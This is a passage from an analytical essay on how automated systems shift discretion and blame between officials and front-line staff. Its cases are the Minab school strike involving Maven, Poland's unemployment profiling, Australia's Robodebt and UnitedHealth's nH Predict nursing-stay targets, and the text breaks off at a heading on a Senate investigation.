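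This account comes from a few unnamed sources describing a secret process. Some of them may also have had a reason to blame the commanders, because the DIA would otherwise take most of the blame for its outdated entry. But the account fits what is known about the schedule, and the Pentagon has published nothing that contradicts it.

As far as anyone has reported, the commanders did not know that the list included a school. They accepted old intelligence for many targets at once, much as a manager who lowers a fraud cut-off accepts that more people will be wrongly flagged without knowing who they will be. A lower-ranking officer who then handled the Minab target would have seen what looked like an ordinary military site. That officer could perhaps have searched for the address, but had been given little reason to.

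Political leaders had already removed another check. Allam (2026) reported in ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm, which had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told her the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. They also said the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Like the Israeli leadership's order of 7 October 2023, that change passed discretion down the ranks by order, not through software.

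Bloomberg published the most detailed findings on the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm staff in September 2026, after speaking to officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarised them in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. Under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut this staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike.

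### The software and the analysts

Bloomberg's investigation also found that the military had relied too much on AI. Maven let staff do hours of work on proposed target lists in minutes, and some people at Central Command expected the program to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. The staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that a person or the program had checked the intelligence. This resembles automation bias, except that there was no recommendation to accept.

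This appears to contradict CNN's report that commanders bypassed alerts. Both accounts could be right if the alerts came from a different system, or if they warned generally that many entries were old without specifically mentioning the school. Responsibility depends on whether commanders chose to override a warning or staff mistakenly waited for one that the software was never built to give.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats the update as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The update shows that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had broken any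 obligation. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and therefore don't get them.

A fairly junior planner may also have made a weighty choice, hidden in a settings menu. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, such platforms let military planners select which datasets feed the recommendations, and can flag old data and prompt staff to verify it. If Maven worked this way in February, a planner may have configured it badly, but no published evidence shows that this happened.

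Other accounts blame people and largely clear the technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said the Minab base was a "deliberate" target, one that staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. In this account, the fault lay with the thousands of people who compile target lists, and AI might have caught the error because it can compare images and search public records faster than they can. Officials quoted by the New York Times in March also thought a common kind of human error was more likely than a fault in new technology.

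They were probably right about where the error started, but "humans" includes both junior analysts and senior commanders. The one analyst known to have spotted the change got it right. Albergotti was writing in March, months before CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings. Blaming the people who compile the lists, without asking who decided to use those lists unverified, could turn junior analysts into a moral crumple zone. Maven is still relevant even if the error in the database was human, because the program helped the military act on far more entries in a day than it otherwise could have. Albergotti warned that automation could, in the worst case, make deadly errors at scale.

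### Baker's case that judgment disappeared

Baker rejects the choice between blaming AI and blaming human error. In his view, Maven removed judgment rather than moving it to someone else. He observes that no set of rules fits every case, so an organisation needs people who notice exceptions. But it can't readily admit this, because its authority depends on appearing to follow its rules. People therefore exercise this judgment informally, in meetings and arguments over reports, where it looks like delay, so anyone who tries to make the organisation faster is likely to cut it.

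Baker argues that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has written bureaucracy into software, though Karp believes he is destroying it. Baker quotes Karp's admiration for the way bees pass on information without weekly reports or presentations to senior leaders. In Baker's view, the software keeps the rules as columns on the screen but removes the occasions on which somebody might have questioned a target, so the bureaucracy "runs exactly as written". The school was listed on Google Maps, but Baker remarks that nobody searched, and that nobody was going to at 1,000 decisions an hour.

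The pace on the first day was much slower than that. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so just 20 people sharing the work would have had nearly half an hour for each target. A ten-minute search on each target would have taken about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for each of the 20 people. Staff had less time than in earlier wars because the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. But their leaders set the deadline, and the software didn't make a search impossible.

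CNN's reporting is a bigger problem for Baker, who wrote his essay about four months before it appeared. If the written procedure told staff to re-verify old intelligence and commanders bypassed it, the bureaucracy did not run exactly as written. Somebody was still free to depart from the rules, and did so to go faster. Baker partly allows for this in his conclusion, where he insists that people decided to speed up targeting and to start the war, and that talk of an "AI problem" helps them avoid responsibility. His argument describes the lower ranks better, where people could process a target but had few opportunities to question it.

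Even there, Maven may not have been the cause. Baker recounts a similar mistake from 1999, when NATO was bombing Yugoslavia and its commander, General Wesley Clark, demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA proposed a government procurement office in Belgrade and worked out its location from three outdated maps. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy, which had recently moved, and killed three journalists. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database did not include it. An analyst phoned headquarters that night to express doubts, but the strike went ahead. So a demand for volume, an outdated database and an analyst without influence can produce this kind of disaster without any AI. Maven adds the ability to process many more such targets at once.

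Baker's best evidence that slowness can be useful comes from Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who studied urgent airstrikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The British officers who led some shifts in the allied air operations centre reconsidered the risks before approving a strike, while American leaders pressed ahead. Fyfe found that the British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. The British also worked under stricter rules, so this was not a controlled comparison, and their caution may have let some real targets escape. These officers were also in charge of their shifts, and a junior analyst with the same doubts might have achieved no more than the one who phoned headquarters in 1999.

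### Counting strikes without checking them

An activity metric is especially misleading when nobody checks the results. In Operation Igloo White, which began in the late 1960s, the US Air Force scattered about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's jungle supply route to its forces in the south. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where truck convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The sensors could not tell a truck from an ox cart, and the North Vietnamese fooled them with recordings of engines. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. Reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks, and Air Force staff joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater". According to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam.

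Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, sees a similar fixation in the Iran war. He told *Newsweek* that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether a strike was right, regardless of whether a person or a machine chose the target.

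American forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages. After Minab, they finished the first two within a week, and both indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources told him that nobody had ordered this stage as of early July, and one of them said the Pentagon was "in damage control". About a year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the DIA's director later lost his job. But a US official told CNN that a separate independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage after Minab.

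As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of that investigation either. The general in charge reportedly submitted a first version in April, and in May Cooper said that the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Trump later said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The analyst who noticed the playground in 2019 had evidently found no working procedure for raising concerns about a target. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for doing so and what review follows.

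## Benefits offices in Poland and Australia

Bovens and Zouridis expected front-line staff to lose discretion in the kind of work benefits agencies do. Poland and Australia both automated some of this work in the mid-2010s. In Polish job centres a computer scored unemployed people, but clerks still asked the questions and typed in the answers. Australia went further and stopped requiring staff to verify earnings before the government sent someone a debt notice.

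### Three profiles from 24 questions

From May 2014 to June 2019, Poland's roughly 340 local job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles". The labour ministry promised that a scored questionnaire would replace clerks' subjective judgment with uniform criteria. The ministry also needed a way to ration help, because money for training and subsidised work was short. Officials believed that many people registered only for the free health insurance that came with unemployed status.

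The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A clerk asked the other 16 questions in an interview and chose each answer from a list on the screen. Each answer carried points, which the software combined into two scores, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness" to work. More points meant worse prospects. The software compared the scores with fixed cut-offs and proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

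Profile I was for people likely to find work quickly. They received job referrals, and other help only in justified cases. People in profile II could get everything the job centre offered, but could lose their unemployed status if they refused to cooperate. People in profile III could get only special programmes and outsourced services that many areas barely provided. According to an article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling help for an unemployed person"), gives an average of about 80% for profile II over the scheme's five years.

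Her figures also show what people received. Each column gives selected items as a share of all the help provided to people in that profile:

| Type of help | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job referral | 59.2% | 43.8% | 30.6% (special programmes or supported employment only) |
| Advice interview | 10.0% | 11.5% | 24.2% |
| Individual careers counselling | 8.6% | 10.1% | 18.0% |
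| Referral to an internship | 2.1% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Money to start a business | 5.0% | 3.2% | Not listed |

More than half of the help given to people in profile III, whom the program rated as furthest from a job, was advice, counselling and information.

The ministry decided how large each group should be. The target in an internal report from 2013 was a split as close as possible to 20–60–20, and the ministry had the formula adjusted on pilot data until it produced roughly those shares. In 2015, after parliament had passed the law, the ministry quietly changed the target to 15–70–15. It estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. The project's statistician joined late and worked towards proportions that the ministry had already chosen, although Bovens and Zouridis's thesis would lead one to expect a programmer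 or statistician behind such a decision.

### An override rate of 0.58%

Clerks changed the computer's proposal in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 letter from the ministry to job-centre directors, cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"), a later study by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), confirms the figure and shows that it covers the first six months, when clerks accepted 99.4% of the proposed profiles. About half the clerks and nearly a third of job centres had changed none. Overrides probably became more common later, but they stayed below 4%.

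Accepting a profile was easier than changing it. A clerk who disagreed had to type a justification, and a message warned that the system recorded every change. The ministry could then inspect the decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider results in detail and also feared how their supervisors would react if someone later questioned a change.

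The ministry nevertheless treated the low rate as evidence that the tool worked. A standard way to validate such a test is to check whether its scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. In its documents, the ministry instead pointed to the lack of "mass opposition" to the profiles from job-centre staff, and proposed relying on the clerks' intuition to reveal mistakes. Yet it acknowledged in the same documents that clerks avoided making corrections. It later added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage clerks to make them.

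In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed staff in 190 job centres and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Eighteen per cent always changed it, 40% usually changed it, 9% changed it half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% always left it alone. If "usually" means three times out of four, staff changed nearly 60% of the profiles they disagreed with. Since they changed fewer than 4% of all profiles, they would have disagreed with fewer than 7%.

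The clerks may have exaggerated their independence, in which case they disagreed more often than that. If they answered accurately, they rarely saw a profile they thought was wrong. This could be because the program worked well, but many clerks had also influenced the result before it appeared.

### How clerks shaped the answers

The ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire from interviewees to keep them from choosing answers that suited them. The questions therefore sounded open-ended, although the possible answers were fixed. One asked what the person was able or ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The options included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way and working without a contract.

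Few people would think of all these unprompted. Someone may offer only one suggestion if the clerk reads out the question and waits, but several if the clerk explains it with examples, and so seem keener to work in the record. One experienced clerk said this question caused so much confusion that "we need to steer" the conversation. In the 2019 survey, 82% of clerks said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and all of them helped people understand the questions at least sometimes.

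Clerks also had to fit people's circumstances into the available answers. Another question asked what made it difficult to take up work. It had more than 20 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them, and there was no "other" option. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks handled homelessness in different ways:

- Some ticked the nearest answer. One chose "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if she thought it was hygiene.
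- Some asked further questions until they found a problem that was on the list, such as poor health.
- Some made sure that the person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

The last approach is the clearest use of discretion, because the clerk chooses the outcome first. A clerk who ticks "too much competition" has to tick something and may not be aiming for any particular profile, so it is harder to say how much she is deciding. But her choice still affects the score, and a colleague could reasonably have chosen differently.

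Clerks also had to interpret conditional answers. If someone would agree to a three-hour daily commute only if the job paid well enough, the clerk had to decide whether this counted as "ready". Clerks sometimes skipped a question because they thought they knew the answer. For example, a clerk might infer from past refusals of job offers that someone lacked motivation, although the person might have had good reasons for refusing or their situation might have changed.

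None of this counted as an override. Suppose a clerk interviews 1,000 people and expects the program to put 100 of them in the wrong profile. She adjusts an answer for 94 of them and formally changes the result for the other six. The ministry would record an override rate of 0.6%, although she had determined the profiles of 10% of the people she interviewed. An override rate counts only formal changes to the result, so it is a poor measure of discretion when the person who can make those changes also enters the data.

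Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks who were reluctant to override the program also worked around it without openly correcting it. This resembles the invisible discretion that Jorna and Wagenaar found in Dutch subsidies. The interviews show that clerks could steer the result and that some did. The survey shows that rewording questions was common, but much of it may have helped people answer accurately. Nobody seems to have measured how often a reworded question or an approximate answer changed someone's profile in Poland.

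### Short interviews and bonuses

In 2014 each client counsellor, the clerk responsible for these interviews, had an average caseload of 234 unemployed people. Research for a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, described an office where interviews lasted about seven minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, an average of at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions.

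Fifteen seconds is hardly enough to explain an ambiguous question and listen to the answer, so clerks probably guessed some answers or skipped some questions. Many interviews also took place in shared offices, where people may have been reluctant to mention an illness or a prison sentence. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) uses the same case to argue that clerks' ability to oversee such a program depends on policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as on the mental habits behind automation bias.

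Job centres also received more money if a high share of the people they helped found work, and they could pay it out as staff bonuses. Flaszyńska reports that the poorly paid staff often saw the bonus as an extra month's salary. One manager told employees to use the exception in the rules to offer training to motivated people in profile I, because they were almost certain to complete it and raise the office's success rate. He called this picking raisins. Some offices saw people in profile III as rarely as twice a year, and people in profile II up to once a week.

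The success rate is better than a count of interviews because it measures whether people found jobs. But it also rewards staff for helping people who would have found one anyway, as Peter Blau saw employment counsellors do. The bonuses are good evidence of why clerks favoured some people when handing out training, but weaker evidence of why they recorded particular answers, which lack of time explains more directly.

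Clerks already had considerable discretion before the reform. About 90% of the unemployed belonged to a legal priority group, and there was far too little help for all of them, so job-centre staff had to choose who received it. Profiling moved part of that choice up to the ministry, but its questionnaire also required clerks to assess how willing a person was to work, and no law specified how. This was a new kind of judgement, since the old groups had depended mostly on facts such as age or length of unemployment.

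### The constitutional ruling and the end of profiling

Unemployed people had no right to appeal against their profiles and could not see which answers the clerk had ticked. One man told the researchers he had not known that the interview was for profiling, or which profile he had received. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) called for a right of appeal in a summary of its report. The report drew on statistics from 100 job centres and on interviews with officials and unemployed people.

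The foundation also asked the ministry to disclose the questions and the scoring. The ministry refused, arguing that people would manipulate their answers, but in April 2016 an administrative court ruled in the foundation's favour. According to Flaszyńska, the questionnaire did eventually circulate online, and some people gave answers that would put them in profile III so that the job centre would leave them alone.

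Poland's human rights commissioner took the scheme to the country's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, which ruled unanimously against it on 6 June 2018. The court objected mainly on formal grounds, because parliament had left it to a ministerial regulation to specify what personal data the tool could use, when it should have done so in a statute. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the scores were accurate or whether clerks had applied them consistently.

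The state audit office found that people misunderstood some of the profiling questions, which could put them in the wrong profile. In a ministry survey of 327 job centres in 2016, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June.

Flaszyńska thinks clerks share some of the blame for the failure. They complained that a profile prevented them from helping someone, although they had assigned the profile themselves and could have changed it. She describes the rules accurately but overlooks the green warning and the four-minute interviews. She also criticises the decision to tie each kind of help rigidly to a profile, and says training didn't make clear enough that the tool should support clerks' judgment rather than replace it.

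The ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and added space for written answers. When Flaszyńska contacted every job centre in January 2020, all 317 that replied said they could still identify the people furthest from work. One had introduced its own letter codes, with A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III. That centre was still using the old categories, but without a scoring program and without restricting what help a person could receive.

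### Income averaging in Australia

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings. It compared what recipients had told Centrelink with the yearly totals that employers had given to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply fortnightly figures, the scheme could divide the employer's total evenly across the fortnights.

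Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. She reports this correctly. Averaging spreads her total earnings of A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. Assume, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

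| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | Not relevant | A$125 |

The averaged figures imply that her benefit should have been reduced by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, this creates a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing. The tax office's total is correct, but averaging assigns half of her wages to months when she had no job.

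Averaging is harmless for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but when earnings vary it can also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rules, someone on benefit all year who alternates between earning A$300 and nothing should lose A$75 of benefit every second fortnight. Averaging treats them as earning A$150 every fortnight, so their benefit isn't reduced at all. An annual total isn't enough to work out what a person was entitled to in a particular fortnight, and before Robodebt it was the job of compliance staff to find out.

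### The check that the government removed

When tax data did not match a person's own reports, compliance officers used to examine the file, ask for payslips and, if necessary, obtain payroll records from the employer. They sometimes used averaging, but usually only after trying other ways to find the real figures. The work was slow, and the department reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, whereas by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

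Robodebt made recipients do the checking. The letters asked people to confirm or correct their earnings online, which in some cases required payslips more than five years old. Early letters did not give the phone number of the team handling the scheme. If someone did not respond, or accepted the annual total without realising how the program would use it, the program could calculate a debt by averaging that total, without an officer ever contacting the employer.

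Senior officials in the department designed the scheme, and ministers approved it. In the 2015 budget, the government expected the wider package of welfare compliance measures to save about A$1.7 billion over five years. Savings on that scale depended on a volume of cases that the old checks would have prevented. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in late 2014 that this kind of averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was needed.

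A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about the need for legislation. Morrison rejects that finding. The commission concluded that the scheme was unfair and unlawful and criticised senior officials who had failed to act on legal advice.

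Junior staff had also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 to explain that the new process was producing debts people did not owe. Senior officials heard her concerns, but the department continued averaging. Taylor's job had taught her how to check a debt properly, but she couldn't restore the check for everyone else.

Outside warnings also had little effect. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other recipients could not easily learn of them. In 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that also cast doubt on the legality of averaging, but officials left it in draft. The government stopped relying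 on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It later repaid what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Investigators looked for individual responsibility well above the level of the compliance officers. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the service's code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people referred to it by the royal commission, but reversed that decision in February 2025. Elish's moral crumple zone therefore fits Robodebt poorly, at least with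 regard to the official inquiries.

### Who could correct a mistake

Robodebt has the first two steps of the downward path, since automation reduced the work needed to raise each debt and the budget depended on raising many debts. But senior officials and ministers made that volume possible by adopting a rule that an annual income total was good enough evidence in every case, so no junior employee had to loosen any standards. Compliance officers lost the discretion they had used to protect people from false debts.

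In Poland, the ministry took control of the categories and cut-offs, and could move hundreds of thousands of people between categories by changing a target. Clerks still controlled many of the answers, which gave them some power over individual results. They had no quota for any particular profile, so the Polish case supports only part of the claim that automated systems pass choices down to junior staff. It shows that an operator can control an important input even when official statistics suggest that the computer decides almost everything.

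In Poland, a clerk could correct a profile immediately by typing a reason, but the unemployed person often did not know there was anything to correct and had no formal way to appeal against a refusal. Australians could ask for a review and then go to a tribunal, where some won. But they first had to recognise that the government's calculation was wrong, and a successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt while the department went on averaging other people's incomes.

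## Predicted nursing stays in US Medicare Advantage

The American insurer UnitedHealth kept human checks, unlike Robodebt, which raised debts without an officer checking what people had earned. UnitedHealth says only a doctor can refuse to pay for a patient's care. But its subsidiary naviHealth required the staff who prepared those cases to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes almost exactly equal to the number a computer program had predicted. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT revealed this target in 2023, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

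Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. The government pays for care directly in traditional Medicare, but in Medicare Advantage, which had more than 31 million members in 2023, it pays private insurers to provide cover. These plans often have lower premiums, but the insurers have more freedom to refuse treatment and can profit by spending less on it.

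Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. For decades, some homes kept patients as long as possible or billed for care the patients didn't need. An insurer trying to save money therefore has good reason to ask when a patient could safely go home.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions on a screen, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar patients in a database of six million people and estimates the hours of therapy, the length of stay and the discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted 17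 days.

Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias at Berkeley, told STAT that a patient's length of stay depends on more than biology, including whether relatives can help and whether the patient can afford to remain. If past patients left because their money ran out, their short stays lower the program's predictions. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni pointed out that a prediction based on an average will be too short for the sickest patients. In 2023 naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy. Several former employees found the program helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, and objected only to how managers used it.

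### Frances Walter's 17 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, aged 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth, which UnitedHealth did not yet own. The nH Predict algorithm estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days, and naviHealth's staff repeatedly cited this estimate when assessing whether she still qualified for cover. Two days before she was refused further cover, a naviHealth medical director, one of the doctors who make the final decisions, cited the 16.6 days again and concluded that she had recovered enough to leave.

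The insurer stopped paying for the patient's care on day 17. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. While she fought the decision, she spent her life savings and had to enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

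naviHealth told STAT that it does not use the tool to decide coverage, only to help families and nursing homes plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) repeats this and says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Walter's medical director did cite the prediction, although he or she might have refused further care without it.

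The company itself says that case managers use nH Predict to help choose the date of the next review, subject to their clinical judgement. The prediction therefore influences when someone reconsiders whether the patient should stay. Former staff told STAT that managers wanted the reviews timed so that patients could leave on the predicted day.

### The 3% and 1% targets

In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, according to internal documents. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so one patient could stay an extra week if others left early. For example, ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay just under 101 days in total. Applied to each patient separately, the target would have left almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is under five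 hours.

One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. If the program predicts 20 days for everyone, the targets allow this much extra time:

| Patients | Extra time at 3% (2022) | Extra time at 1% (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 | 6 days | 2 days |
| 27 | 16 days | 5 days |

If one of 27 patients unexpectedly needed two more weeks of intravenous antibiotics, the extra days would fit within the group's 2022 allowance but not its 2023 one. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. A patient who returns to hospital on day 5 of a predicted 20 therefore frees 15 days for the others, even though she is sicker than expected. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, so comparing the two percentages may overstate how much the target tightened.

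Even a case manager who made no mistakes could miss the target by chance. Suppose the predictions are right on average, and patients need an average of 20 days with a standard deviation of 8 days (an invented figure). For 100 patients, the average stay has a standard error of 8/√100 = 0.8 days, or 4% of the prediction. If everyone stayed exactly as long as they needed, the case manager would have about a 40% chance of exceeding the 1% limit and a 23% chance of exceeding 3%. She could reduce that risk only by sending some people home early.

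Former case managers said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, said naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

naviHealth replied that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. If a case manager missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons, and they did not apply it to individual patients. The documents support the last point. But they also list the target among an individual case manager's goals, and a staff presentation tracked results against it month by month.

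### Who could extend a stay

UnitedHealth says its roughly 2,000 case managers may approve more care, but only its medical directors, of whom there are about 122, may refuse it. This rule should protect patients, because a case manager acting alone can err only in the patient's favour. But the length-of-stay target discouraged case managers from approving more care, since every extra day counted against them.

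Former staff described having less power than that. They said they had to request extensions and that doctors turned down most of these requests. The company's description dates from 2026, so the procedure may have changed between the two accounts.

In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that doctors were ending cover for patients whom case managers had marked as not ready to leave, including some still on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read the whole file. If the supervisor was right, at least one doctor with formal authority to decide was not using it properly.

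Managers could also restrict or restore case managers' discretion. Until November 2023, staff handling admission requests had to send those from certain groups, including most permanent nursing-home residents, straight to a doctor. Employees said the doctors almost always refused them. naviHealth disputed this, but said it did not know its refusal rates. On 8 November it told staff to use more of their own judgement. One employee said managers then asked them to log approvals for nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. The company's spokesperson was unaware of this instruction.

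Like the Polish clerks, case managers entered the answers used to calculate each score. They could have described a patient as more disabled to get a longer predicted stay, which would also have made the target easier to meet, but STAT reported no instance of this.

Case managers had some discretion because the target covered the whole group, so they could choose whose stay to try to extend. But executives had fixed the total number of days, and a doctor could refuse any extension. The arrangement mainly passed down responsibility. Case managers answered to supervisors for the total and faced families over refusals they had not issued. Lynch told angry relatives that she was only a messenger. Her position was close to a moral crumple zone, although the lawsuits that followed blame the companies, not their case managers. The evidence for the targets is strong because it comes from internal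 documents, while the account of daily pressure relies mostly on a few former employees.

### Why appeal reversals are not an error rate

Patients could appeal to an outside Medicare contractor, but winning often gained them only a few days. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won. She said another refusal nearly always followed. Gloria Bent won two appeals in 2022 for her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost a third days later. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. naviHealth says repeated refusals can be legitimate, for example when a patient who needed a ramp at home now has one.

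The "90% error rate" that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The figure comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong evidence and a supportive doctor are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be much lower than 90%.

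Potter's figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole show how little appeals reveal about the share of refusals that are wrong. In 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these, or 384,000, and won at least 80% of the appeals, or about 307,000. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 9.6% of all refusals were wrong. If everyone who did not appeal also had a good case, the figure could be nearly 98%. To narrow this range, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed.

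Appeals can also fail to correct a mistake. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict estimated a 15-day stay, and UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, stopped paying soon afterwards. She lost her first two appeals, so anyone relying on statistics from those stages would count the refusal as correct. A judge then ruled that the insurer should pay in full, but by that time her bill was almost $40,000.

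The 0.2% figure is also doubtful for nursing stays. STAT reported that patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation care in 2022. If that were 0.2% of such decisions, Medicare Advantage insurers would have ended care more than 113 million times that year. The lawsuit's figure probably covers a much broader range of claims.

### The Senate investigation and the Lokken lawsuit

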